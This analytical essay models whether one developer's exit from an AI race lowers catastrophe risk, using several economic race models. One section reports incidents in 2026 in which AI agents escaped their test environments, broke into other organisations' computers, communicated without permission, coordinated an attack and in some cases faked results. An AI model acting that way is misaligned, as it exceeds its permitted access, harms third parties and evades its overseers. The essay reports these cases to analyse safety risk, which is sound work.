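When the slow rival leaves, the total accident rate halves. That alone would cut the risk of a catastrophe from 13.8 to 6.9 percent, but the average length of the race also rises from 3.4 to 4.5 years, so the risk falls only to 9.1 percent. The identical rival's exit also halves the accident rate, but it doubles the length of the race, so the risk stays the same. The safer rival adds little danger and helps finish the race quickly, so its exit makes a catastrophe more likely.

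### Why distance from winning matters

The claim that fewer developers means less danger therefore holds best for a developer with almost no chance of winning. Such a developer hardly shortens the race by taking part, so the race lasts about as long without it. If the slow rival in the table had a success rate of zero, its exit would cut the risk from 16.7 to 9.1 percent.

When every contestant adds to the danger, a developer that is unlikely to win can still lower the risk substantially by dropping out. If the rival's accident rate is 0.02 but its success rate is only 0.004, it would win about 2 percent of successful races, yet its exit lowers the risk by more than 7 points, from 16.4 to 9.1 percent. Under winner-only risk, the exit of a developer with a 2 percent chance of winning cannot lower the risk by more than 2 points.

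A trailing developer can still have a fair chance of winning, and its exit may not reduce the risk. If a rival trails the leader but has a success rate of 0.15 and an accident rate of 0.015, its ratio of accidents to successes is the same as the leader's, so its exit would not change the risk. The exit of a very slow developer may not help either. If its success rate is 0.02, its exit helps only if its accident rate is above 0.002, and a developer with weak systems might fall below that if danger rises with capability.

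Whether a rival's exit raises or lowers the risk can depend on who else is still racing. Suppose the same leader faces a reckless rival, with an accident rate of 0.04 and a success rate of 0.10, and a moderate one, with rates of 0.006 and 0.04. The total risk is 16.3 percent. If the moderate rival quits first, the risk rises to 16.7 percent, because the reckless rival has longer to cause an accident. If the reckless rival quits first, the risk falls to 9.8 percent, and the moderate rival's exit then lowers it to 9.1 percent. The direction changes because the moderate rival's ratio of accident rate to success rate, 0.15, is lower than the group's while the reckless rival is racing but higher than the leader's.

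The winner's system may also be dangerous once it is in use. The slow rival in the table wins 20 percent of successful races, the same share as in the earlier winner-only example, where the leader's system carried a 10 percent risk and the rival's 20 percent. When these risks are combined with the danger from the race itself, the total risk is 24.1 percent before the exit and 18.2 percent after it. The exit removes both the danger this rival creates while racing and the chance that its riskier system wins.

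### What the constant rates leave out

Constant rates imply that a developer that has worked for five years is no closer to success than one that started yesterday. Real developers make progress, and the leader's finishing date may be fairly predictable. Suppose the leader will certainly finish in three years and the trailing developer can't finish sooner. If each has an accident rate of 0.02 a year, the trailing developer's exit cuts the risk of an accident from 11.3 to 5.8 percent and doesn't lengthen the race. How much an exit lengthens the race depends on how likely the departing developer was to finish first.

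The first success may not end the danger, because commercial developers may carry on after a rival has succeeded to get a product of their own. Suppose each developer continues until it either succeeds or causes a catastrophe. The leader and its identical rival then each have a 9.1 percent chance of causing one, for a combined risk of 17.4 percent. The rival's exit cuts this to 9.1 percent, whereas it would change nothing if the first success ended the danger. Even the safer rival's exit now helps, lowering the risk from 13.4 to 9.1 percent.

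In Gan's model, too, each lab completes its own course whatever the others do. When he fixes the hazard per lab, total risk rises with the number of labs in every case he calculates. So anyone who thinks a careful, fast rival makes the race safer has to believe that its success would stop the others' dangerous work.

### When every developer faces the same unknown threshold

It is reasonable to assume that accidents are independent when the danger is a dropped test tube, but less so when it depends on an unknown fact about the technology. During the Second World War, physicists in both the American and the German atomic programmes worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The answer depended on physics and was the same for both countries. If two developers each have an independent 10 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 19 percent, and one developer's exit cuts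 it to 10 percent. If both would cause a catastrophe under exactly the same conditions, the total is 10 percent whether or not one of them exits.

Polborn (2025) models this second kind of danger in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, a working paper from Vanderbilt University. Two or more players each develop their own version of a technology. Each chooses a level x, where a higher x means fewer restrictions and a stronger technology. A catastrophe occurs if the highest x chosen reaches a critical level, which nobody knows in advance. Otherwise, each player's chance of winning is its own x^α divided by the sum of everyone's x^α, so a larger α makes an advantage in strength more decisive. A catastrophe is worth −1 to every player, losing without a catastrophe is worth 0, and winning is worth π, which can differ between players.

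Every player can cause the catastrophe, but the risk depends only on the least restrained one. Any player with tighter restrictions will therefore loosen them to match, because this improves its chances of winning without adding risk. In any equilibrium where players do not randomise, they all choose the same restrictions, even if some value winning much less than others.

The player that values winning most determines how strict the shared level can be, since it has the strongest reason to be less careful than the others. The loosest possible level is always an equilibrium, because no player can reduce the risk by being careful alone. Safer equilibria may also exist, and Polborn focuses on the safest, on the grounds that players would naturally coordinate on it.

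If all players have relaxed their restrictions equally in equilibrium, one player's exit has no direct effect. It matters only if the others change their restrictions in response, and that change can be harmful. Polborn finds that a lone developer would be safer than two competitors, but that adding competitors beyond two reduces the risk, provided that nobody values winning more than avoiding a catastrophe. With many rivals, a small relaxation is less likely to decide who wins, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each player.

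In Polborn's example, the risk rises in proportion to x. If α is 3 and every player values winning at 0.1, the risk is 6.1 percent with three players and 6.7 percent with two, so one exit from a group of three would raise the risk slightly. A second exit would leave one player, who would have no reason to take a risk because there would be nobody to beat.

When strength matters much more, Polborn's formula overstates the benefit of extra players. With α at 30, it gives a risk of 42 percent for two players and 32 percent for five. But the formula only rules out gains from relaxing restrictions a little. With five players, one of them could gain by relaxing its restrictions further, which would raise its chance of winning from one in five to better than even. The paper's full equilibrium condition, which rules out gains from changes of any size, gives a risk of about 38 percent for five players,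 so two is still the riskiest number, but by a smaller margin.

Who leaves can matter more than how many remain. Suppose α is again 3, and one of three players values winning at 0.2 while the other two value it at 0.1. The risk is 11.1 percent. If the player who values winning most quits, the risk falls to 6.7 percent, but if one of the others quits, it rises to 12 percent.

None of these players is a trailing developer, since equal restrictions give them all the same strength and chance of winning. Polborn briefly considers a version in which developing the technology costs money, so players that care much less about winning may invest less and fall behind. A player that stays behind adds nothing to the danger, because the catastrophe still depends on whoever has gone furthest.

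### When only the frontier is dangerous

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* assumes frontier-only risk, which applies the same logic to capability. Their *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a safety threshold that rises over time, and the hazard depends on how far the more capable of two firms has gone beyond it. If the leader's progress carries a cumulative hazard of 0.10, the risk is 9.5 percent whether one developer trails the leader or ten do, so a trailing developer's exit has no direct effect on the risk.

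Now suppose a trailing developer had a 20 percent chance of overtaking the leader and pushing the frontier further, which would raise the cumulative hazard to 0.15. Its exit would lower the risk from 10.4 to 9.5 percent.

Frontier-only risk requires that a level of capability that proved safe for the leader is also safe for everyone who reaches it later. That is plausible if the danger lies in the technology itself, but less so if it also depends on how carefully each developer works. A trailing developer with weaker safeguards, or one that reached the same capability by a different method, could have an accident that the leader avoided, so its exit would remove some danger. For example, nine laboratories can handle a virus for years without an escape, and a tenth can still let it out.

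## Where the danger has arisen in AI development so far

Between July and September 2026, four AI developers confirmed that systems they were training or testing had broken into other organisations' computers. These intrusions offer some evidence about which developers produce the danger and when, which race models simply assume. The evidence is limited because none of the intrusions was a catastrophe and nobody had won a race to AGI.

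### The intrusions of 2026

The largest case involved OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July, OpenAI's models broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers during a test of their hacking skills and obtained some private data. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research network. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

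Three outside researchers, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents (copies of the models, each working on its own task) communicated without permission, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI chose which dates the researchers could examine and could remove non-public information from what they wrote. The report therefore independently confirms the attack and its scale, but not what happened earlier in training or how well OpenAI responded.

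OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review its own tests. On 30 July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that three of the company's models had entered the systems of three organisations, starting in April. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not noticed anything. On 10 September, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case.

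Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). On 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal broke the story, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. Google said the model stopped each time after it identified the systems as real.

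Three of the four accidents, those at Anthropic, Meta and Google, happened in tests run by the same outside firm, Irregular, where mistakes in the set-up gave the models internet access that they should not have had. A spokesperson for Irregular described Google's problem as the same one that had affected other AI companies, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). In the fourth, the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models got onto the internet on their own.

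A shared fault makes one developer's exit less valuable. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a shared tester's set-up is faulty, and each of three developers has a 50 percent chance of an accident if it is. The chance of at least one accident is 8.8 percent with three developers and 7.5 percent with two. If each developer instead had an independent 5 percent chance of an accident, one exit would reduce the chance of at least one accident from 14.3 to 9.8 percent.

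On 15 October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that AI companies had told it of more cases, in which their models reached the live systems of several Indian organisations during research and testing. Aryan reported in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that the models had read personal data and confidential records, and that none of the organisations had detected them. Several companies were involved, but CERT-In did not name them, according to iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*. It is therefore unclear whether the developers responsible were ahead or behind.

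### Danger before anyone has won

The break-in at Hugging Face weakens the comparison with a contest to build a bridge, because an AI model, unlike a losing bridge design on paper, can act on outside computers while its developer is still training it. OpenAI found that its agents had first reached the internet without permission in May, during training runs for research models it never meant to release. The break-in doesn't refute winner-only risk, because that is an assumption about catastrophes.

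A developer may be more dangerous before it releases a model than afterwards. Anthropic tested its models without some of its product safeguards to find out what the models could do, and it believes those safeguards would have blocked the intrusions. Much of this danger is what Gan calls step hazard, which ends as soon as a developer quits.

A defender of winner-only risk could reasonably object that small intrusions are weak evidence about catastrophes, which might require a far more capable system than any developer now has. A laboratory worker's infection with a dangerous virus is already the first step of a possible pandemic, but nobody has shown that copying a few hundred rows from a database is a first step towards anything comparable.

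However, the winner will also have to train and test its system, and so will any close rivals. Just before somebody wins, several developers may be testing systems almost as capable as the winner's. The strict assumption holds only if the ability to cause a catastrophe appears at the very end and not before, or if the developers' containment works much better than it did in 2026.

### Whether the danger follows the frontier

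The Hugging Face case gives some support to frontier-only risk. A highly capable research model did most of the damage, and it needed no configuration error to get out. OpenAI also tightened its safeguards because of what its next model, Astra, could do. In November, more than two dozen people told the news site Axios about disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic over unreleased models that were more powerful than anything on sale. Some described tests in which these models were difficult or impossible to control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Axios did not name these people, so outsiders can't easily check their accounts.

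New dangers may well appear first at the leading developer, but they are frontier-only risks only if they don't recur when others catch up. That may happen quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged by about four months. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July models soon. If a developer four months behind can have the same accident four months later, the danger is a delayed every-contestant risk.

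The cases at Anthropic and Google are harder to reconcile with the idea that only frontier models pose a risk. Anthropic's models used basic techniques, so a model some way behind the frontier could presumably have done the same. The Gemini model was not Google's latest, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. The incidents also occurred at four different developers, so some of them happened at a developer that was behind, unless each developer was in the lead at the time of its own incidents.

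It is less clear whether more capable models are more likely to cause such incidents. Of the three Claude models, the oldest carried on after recognising that its target was real, the second suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself that it was not, and the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated cases rather than a controlled comparison. OpenAI saw the opposite trend within a single training run that contributed to its July model, where unauthorised communication between agents became more common as training went on. A model can get better at both breaking in and recognising when it should stop, and the hazard depends on which improves faster.

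For accidents during training and testing, the evidence fits every-contestant risk better than either alternative, though it does not show that every contestant is equally dangerous. In the earlier example of two developers with equal cumulative hazards of 0.10, one exit cut the risk from 18.1 to 9.5 percent. If the trailing developer's hazard were only 0.01, its exit would cut the risk from 10.4 to 9.5 percent, which is not much better than under frontier-only risk. The incidents of 2026 are compatible with either hazard. The case for every-contestant risk is weaker for catastrophes, because it depends on larger accidents arising in the same way as these small ones.

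### What a developer that is behind can add

A trailing developer could also create dangers that the leader does not, for example by publishing its model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model. After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, which it could not have done if it had already published them. People who download a model can also run it without the safeguards that Anthropic credits with making its products safer than its test versions.

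If a trailing developer has published its model weights, its exit would prevent future releases but would not recall earlier ones. If publication puts a model in the hands of people who are less careful than the leader or who intend harm, it seems too optimistic to assume that only the most advanced model adds danger and that one four months behind adds none. CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, found criminals using AI agents against Indian companies for money, although this alone doesn't show that they used open-weight models.

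Trailing developers might also have weaker security. A developer with less money might protect its weights poorly, making them easier to steal, or might not monitor its models closely enough to notice an intrusion. But the 2026 cases do not show that trailing developers have worse security, and a leader in a hurry can neglect it too. OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

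### Data that would separate the assumptions

METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In September, Fried and Sabin (2026) covered a further batch in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Later that month, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

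We can't tell from these numbers which developer is the most dangerous. Eighty incidents at OpenAI and four at Anthropic would not make OpenAI twenty times as dangerous, because OpenAI may have run more tests, searched its records more thoroughly or counted smaller events. To compare developers, we would also need the number of runs at each.

Anthropic reported six runs with an intrusion among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Four of those runs affected the same organisation, so there were three separate incidents, or about one per 47,000 runs. With so few incidents, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from about one in 230,000 to one in 16,000. The rate also depends on how many of the runs had the faulty set-up, so it would not apply to tests without the fault.

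A similar calculation for OpenAI depends heavily on what counts as an incident. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, the rate was probably between 1 and 4 percent, hundreds of times Anthropic's rate per run. But the agents were helping one another, so it makes more sense to count their 700 contributions as one large incident.

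Researchers could test whether the risk arises only at the frontier or with every developer by comparing the first developer to reach a given level of capability with those that reach it later. If the later developers have almost no incidents at that level, the risk arises only at the frontier. If they have about as many per run as the first, each developer adds its own risk. The comparison would take a lot of testing, because even a second developer with no incidents would need about 141,000 runs to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a rate as high as Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs.

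Later developers may also do better because they have learned from the first. Irregular told the affected developers about its faulty set-up in late July and has since fixed it, so a developer that started testing in the autumn would have avoided the problem without being any more careful. The comparison would have to record which safeguards each developer had and separate accidents in training, accidents in testing and harm from released models, since an exit affects each differently.

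Developers do not yet report incidents consistently enough for any of this. Google did not think its three intrusions warranted public disclosure, and they became public only because a newspaper reported them. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in September that the company was not alone in having no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026) pointed out that the November accounts of uncontrollable models came without comparable measurements over time.

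Testing the assumption that only a deployed winner could cause a catastrophe would require data on how severe incidents are, as well as how often they happen. The assumption becomes more plausible if intrusions during training and testing stay small while models become much more capable, but harder to defend if the damage grows with each generation of models, even if the number of incidents falls.

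## How the developers that remain respond to an exit

When a rival quits, the leader can take more care. In the main case of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this extra care accounted for the whole benefit of an exit. The leader can also slow down, or stop at a less advanced system. But it may gain the departing developer's staff, chips and customers, which could lead it to speed up or take less care.

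### What makes a lab race

Gan models how fast labs choose to move through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on research into stronger models, while safety research always gets 5 percent. Computing power doubles every six months, and better AI speeds up the research. If the labs spend 50 percent of their computing power on research into stronger models, the period lasts 18 months.

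Slowing down has two opposite effects on the danger. Safety knowledge builds up over time, and a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage by 64 percent, so a slower lab is better prepared when it reaches the most dangerous stages. But it also spends longer running the risky systems it already has. At the 50 percent research share, the first effect is much larger, and one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.083. Gan calls this the value of a month, V, and writes it as 8.3 percent. In his main scenario, V shrinks as labs slow down.

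A lab that survives has a business worth B, plus a prize worth Π if it becomes the commercial leader. Since a catastrophe at any lab wipes out both for everyone, each lab tries to maximise

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp),

where H is the cumulative hazard from all the labs, T is the number of months the lab takes to finish, r is its monthly discount rate and p is its chance of winning the prize.

Suppose N labs are moving at the same speed and one of them considers taking a month longer. Its own work produces 1/N of the hazard, so the delay raises its expected payoff by V/N. Waiting costs it r. It also loses some of its chance of the prize, which costs κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ measures how much a head start matters, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, Π/(Π + NB). The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least as large as these two costs together. Multiplying by N gives

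V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. With three labs, r is 0.25 percent, κ is 7.5 percent and π is 0.5, which makes the hurdle 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent. Almost all of it comes from the contest for the prize. If a rule bound all three labs to the same pace, no lab would lose its place in the contest by slowing down. The labs would weigh the whole hazard against the discount rate alone, so the hurdle would fall to 0.25 percent. They would cut research to 0.06 percent of their computing power and take 69 months, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 percent.

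The 75 percent is an illustrative input, not an estimate. Gan took it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that the labs in the model would spend half their computing power on research. His paper is also a preprint. The model is more useful for showing what drives the labs' reactions than for predicting their size.

### Going from three labs to two

With two labs instead of three, the hurdle falls to 5.0 percent. Each lab cuts its research share from 50 to 11 percent, the race takes about 28 months instead of 18, and the risk falls from 75 to 53 percent. Gan assumes in his main version that the industry's total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs, so the risk would have stayed at 75 percent if the two remaining labs had kept to their old pace.

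This assumption does not fit a real exit well. It implies that when one of three labs drops out, each remaining lab's share of the hazard rises from a third to half, so the same work becomes one and a half times as dangerous. Gan adopts the assumption to isolate the labs' incentives and does not claim that it describes the physical danger. But it also affects the incentives, since a lab that produces half of the danger has more reason to be careful than one that produces a third.

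In his alternative version, each lab carries a fixed hazard, equal to a third of the original total, however many others there are. The hurdle becomes

3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π.

For two labs, this is 7.5 percent, slightly below the original 8.25. Making the remaining labs more dangerous therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the hurdle's fall in the main version.

An exit now also has a direct effect. Removing one lab's hazard lowers the total from 1.39 to 0.92, which cuts the risk from 75 to 60 percent before the other labs react. Their response has a smaller effect. With a hurdle of 7.5 percent, the model gives a research share of about 34 percent, a race of about 20 months and a final risk of about 55 percent.

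The table extends the comparison to other exits. The figures for a fixed hazard per lab are new calculations from the paper's equations.

| Labs | Risk before and after, total hazard fixed | Risk before, hazard per lab fixed | After, others unchanged | After, others respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 81% to 75% | 83% | 73% | 75% |
| 3 to 2 | 75% to 53% | 75% | 60% | 55% |
| 2 to 1 | 53% to 6% | 55% | 33% | 4% |

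The two assumptions lead to nearly the same risk with two labs, but for different reasons. Under one, the exit helps only if the remaining labs slow down, while under the other, three-quarters of the benefit arrives even if they don't. The choice of assumption therefore matters a good deal to anyone who doubts that companies would relax after losing a competitor. AI accidents so far have happened at several developers, which favours the assumption that each lab poses its own hazard.

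The last exit has by far the largest effect under either assumption, because the one remaining lab has no rival to beat. The model probably overstates part of this effect, because it assumes that the lab will spend more than four years on a job it could do in 18 months, with no pressure from shareholders or foreign governments to move faster.

### Why the others sometimes speed up

When each lab carries its own hazard and one of four labs exits, the other three go faster, raising their research shares from about 43 to 50 percent. This speedup restores roughly 2 of the 10 points that the exit removed directly. Polborn's model, in which developers choose how much to restrain their technology, has a similar reversal.

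An exit makes the remaining developers slow down a little. It improves their chances of winning, which increases both the gain from speed and the amount they would lose in a catastrophe, but the second increases more. Suppose each developer's existing business is worth 100 and the prize is worth 300. With three equal developers, each expects 200 in total, and a month's head start adds about 5.0 to that. With two, each expects 250, and a month's head start adds about 5.6, because a small lead improves the odds more in a close two-way contest. The exit therefore raises the gain from speed by about an eighth and the amount a catastrophe would destroy by a quarter.

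The first effect would be larger if the prize were small compared with the existing business. In this version of the model, going from three labs to two slows the survivors only if the prize is worth more than one lab's existing business. With a prize of 50 instead of 300, the survivors would speed up slightly. So the response depends on how much of the money in AI goes to whichever lab is ahead, which is hard to know in advance.

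These labs are all equals, and a trailing developer's exit changes the odds less. But even a distant rival can put a lot of pressure on a leader if it is the only one. Suppose a lab has a year's lead over its sole competitor, which gives it a 71 percent chance of the prize. With the same values of 100 and 300, each month it saves raises its expected payoff by about 1.5 percent through better odds and by 0.25 percent through earlier profits. If the competitor left, saving time would no longer improve the leader's odds, which would remove about 85 percent of its reason to hurry. If the two labs were level, the gain from better odds would be 2.25 percent, so a year's lead reduces the pressure from the competitor by only a third.

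### When one lab nearly stops

Gan also calculates what happens if one of his three labs slows down on its own and the other two adjust. The third column below shows the risk if they did not adjust.

| Research share of the lab that slows | Rivals' research share | Risk if rivals stay at 50% | Risk after rivals respond | Risk if a rule bound all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 69% | 68% | 52% |
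| 5% | 44% | 67% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 61% | 57% | 6% |

The bottom row is the closest to an exit. At the original pace, each lab contributes 0.462 to the cumulative hazard, but the lab that nearly stops contributes only 0.020. If its rivals carried on as before, the total would be 0.462 + 0.462 + 0.020 = 0.944, and the risk would be 61 percent. The rivals' response lowers the risk further, to 57 percent. Of the 18-point improvement from the original 75 percent, about 14 points come from the lab's own restraint and 4 from its rivals' response. Binding this one lab achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that the same rule would achieve if it bound every lab.

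The slow lab is still in the race, since it would finish after 69 months and keeps roughly a 1 percent chance of the prize. Even so, the result is close to the 55 percent for a full exit when each lab carries its own hazard. It is less consistent with Gan's main comparison between three labs and two, in which a lab's exit does not itself remove any of the danger.

Rivals would also respond less reliably if the lab slowed down only slightly. They respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), and by speeding up if it is smaller. In the main scenario both values equal 3, so they don't react.

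Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about the example that one firm can set. In their model, competitors should slow down if a firm convincingly commits to more safety and a more cautious pace, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work. That firm stays in the race, though, and its rivals slow down because they face a more cautious competitor, whereas an exit leaves them with one fewer competitor.

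Gan's labs can change their speed but not their safety effort, whereas the leader in the model of Armstrong and colleagues can change its safety but has no separate choice of speed. A real leader could change both. It might use the time it gains for precautions, which would make the response larger than in either model, or it might go faster because its position is safer.

The size of the response also depends on how dangerous the race was. Gan repeats his analysis with a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, which lowers the hurdle for three labs to about 1.7 percent. By the same method as before, one lab's exit would directly cut the risk to 17.5 percent, but the survivors' hurdle would fall only to about 1.6 percent. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs settle at a 50 percent research share. In a race that short, speeding up avoids so many dangerous months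 that labs tend to go either very slowly or as fast as they can, and a slightly weaker contest might not change their pace.

### How far a lone survivor goes

A leader might also respond to an exit by stopping at a less advanced technology. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh describe two identical firms that improve their technology at the same constant speed until each decides to stop for good. Each sees immediately when the other stops. A firm earns more if its own technology is better and less if its rival's is. The danger comes only from pushing the most advanced technology further, and it ends once nobody is doing so.

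Because both firms move at the same speed, neither is behind until one quits. The model can therefore show how the remaining firm reacts, but not what happens when a firm that was already behind quits.

A firm in this model should continue as long as the next step raises its future profits by a larger percentage than the chance that the step destroys them. How much the next step is worth depends on the rival. In one of the paper's examples, the firms compete for shares of a market. A firm's potential revenue grows at a rate β as its technology improves, and its share of that revenue is

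e^(γx) / (e^(γx) + e^(γy)),

where x is its own technology, y is its rival's, and γ measures how strongly customers prefer the better product. The percentage gain from a small improvement works out as β plus γ times the rival's share. When the firms are level, the rival has half the market to lose, and the gain is β + γ/2. When the rival is far behind, there are few customers left to win over, and the gain is not much more than β.

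With β = 0.3 and γ = 1, two level firms gain at a rate of 0.8. Suppose the hazard rate at technology t is 0.2e^(0.4t), which reaches 0.8 when t is 3.47. Fudenberg and Koh show that neither firm goes past this point in any equilibrium. If one firm stopped there, the other would see it and have no reason to continue, so neither needs to fear being left behind. Fudenberg and Koh also find a lower limit, about 1.91 in this example, which is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced.

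A remaining developer stops at a point between the two limits that depends on how far its rival got. The table lists the stopping points given by the paper's rule in several cases, with the total hazard accumulated up to each one.

| Technology at which the rival quits | Technology at which the survivor stops | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.91 | 44% |
| 1 | 2.33 | 54% |
| 2 | 2.79 | 64% |
| 3 | 3.26 | 74% |
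| Neither quits before 3.47 | 3.47 | 78% |

The exit doesn't directly affect the risk here, but it can still lower it by reducing what the remaining developer gains from further progress. If its rival quits at 2, the remaining developer continues to 2.79 before stopping, because it still gains something from a bigger lead.

The effect of an exit depends on the kind of competition. If γ is zero, so that better technology wins no customers from the rival, both limits are 1.01 and the exit changes nothing. If γ is 2, the limits are 1.60 and 4.68, so a large response is possible. In another of the paper's examples, better technology lowers the cost of making an ordinary product. In one version of that example, the limits are only 0.51 and 0.59, and a rival that never advanced would reduce the risk by about 3 percentage points.

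These results assume that a better rival never reduces the percentage gain from a firm's own progress. That seems reasonable for close competitors, but a firm that has fallen hopelessly behind may give up. A firm might also invest more once it has the market to itself and can keep all the profits, which the assumption rules out. The argument also weakens when firms learn of an exit late or distrust each other.

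Even in this model, a firm might not choose to quit early. Fudenberg and Koh plot an equilibrium in which, for the values used in the table, both firms continue to 3.47 and stop together. When γ is above about 1.8, one firm stops sooner and the other continues alone, though not as far as the upper limit.

### Whether an exit could embolden the leader

In their conclusion, Fudenberg and Koh consider a different kind of danger, in which a firm close behind the leader contributes almost as much to the danger as the leader does. If one firm quit, the race would then become less dangerous for the one that stays, and they conjecture that this might embolden it to race for longer. They do not prove this, but it is plausible.

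In the same example, suppose that the hazard rate is 50 percent higher, 0.3e^(0.4t), while both firms are racing, and falls to 0.2e^(0.4t) when only one is. If both firms applied the earlier stopping rule to the higher hazard, they would stop together at 2.45, with a total risk of 71 percent. If one firm instead quits at 2, the hazard falls by a third, but the survivor continues to 2.79, which raises the total risk to 74 percent. If the firm had quit at 1, the survivor would have stopped at 2.33 and the total risk would have been only 59 percent. This illustrates the conjecture but is not a solved equilibrium, since firms that foresaw these outcomes might behave differently from the start.

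The labs in Gan's model do not react in this way, even though each lab adds to the danger. A lab that raises the cumulative hazard by 0.01 lowers its expected payoff by about 1 percent, however dangerous the other labs are. Another lab's exit therefore doesn't reduce the percentage a remaining lab loses by adding risk. The exit affects the remaining lab's decision only by changing its chance of winning the prize.

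The labs do speed up when their own work becomes safer. When Gan makes safety research 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their old pace. But they raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, which brings the risk to 66 percent and cancels about a quarter of the improvement.

A trailing developer's exit emboldens the leader only if the trailing developer had made the leader's own next step more dangerous. If the only danger from the trailing developer was an accident in its own data centre, its departure gives the leader no new reason to hurry. But if it would have copied each of the leader's advances with weaker safeguards, the leader had a reason to hold back, and the exit removes it. This second case seems plausible for AI, where ideas spread quickly, but it is much less certain whether any company currently holds back for this reason.

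### When a leaver's resources pass to its rivals

These models assume that a developer's resources leave the race with it, but its chips will still exist and its engineers will probably look for other jobs in the field. The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues fits this case better. It has a fixed pool of resources, and a larger share goes to speed rather than safety as the number of firms grows. If firms leave and the rest absorb their resources, a larger share goes to safety.

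Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. A much simpler calculation shows why such a threshold exists. Suppose a safe win is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent. With N equal firms, each firm's expected value from the arrival of AGI is 80/N − 20, which is about 7 with three firms, zero with four and −4 with five. In the actual model, the chance of catastrophe depends on how the firms divide their resources.

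Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below this critical size. UChicago Harris explains that when there are few firms, extra resources can improve safety because firms have room to spend on both speed and safety. This implies that extra resources make the outcome more dangerous when there are many firms. If a firm leaves a crowded field and its rivals take over its chips, its exit could therefore do harm, while the same transfer among the last few firms might help. Dziuda, one of the economists, suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

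The result appears to conflict with Polborn's earlier model, in which competitors beyond the second reduce recklessness. Firms in that model have no limited budget to divide, so more competitors cannot force them to spend less on safety.

Gan does not study transfers either, but his equations can give a rough idea of their effect. In the version where each lab carries its own hazard, a clean exit by one of three labs lowers the risk from 75 to 60 percent if the others don't change their research shares. If the remaining labs split the departing lab's chips and still use half their computing power for research, they finish in about 16 months instead of 18, and the risk is 65 percent, so the transfer undoes about a third of the direct benefit. If one lab gets all the chips, the risk is about the same, at 64 percent, but that lab finishes three and a half months before the other.

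But in the model's equilibrium, the extra chips would have no effect. The labs were already free to do more research and chose not to, so they would lower their research shares until their pace was the same as before. A real company is unlikely to acquire a rival's data centres and leave its research budget unchanged. This happens in the model because serving customers adds nothing to the labs' final payoff, so they lose nothing by taking computing power away from customers. The model also assumes that safety progress depends on the share of computing power a lab devotes to it, not the amount. In practice, a lab with 50% more chips could do more safety research too.

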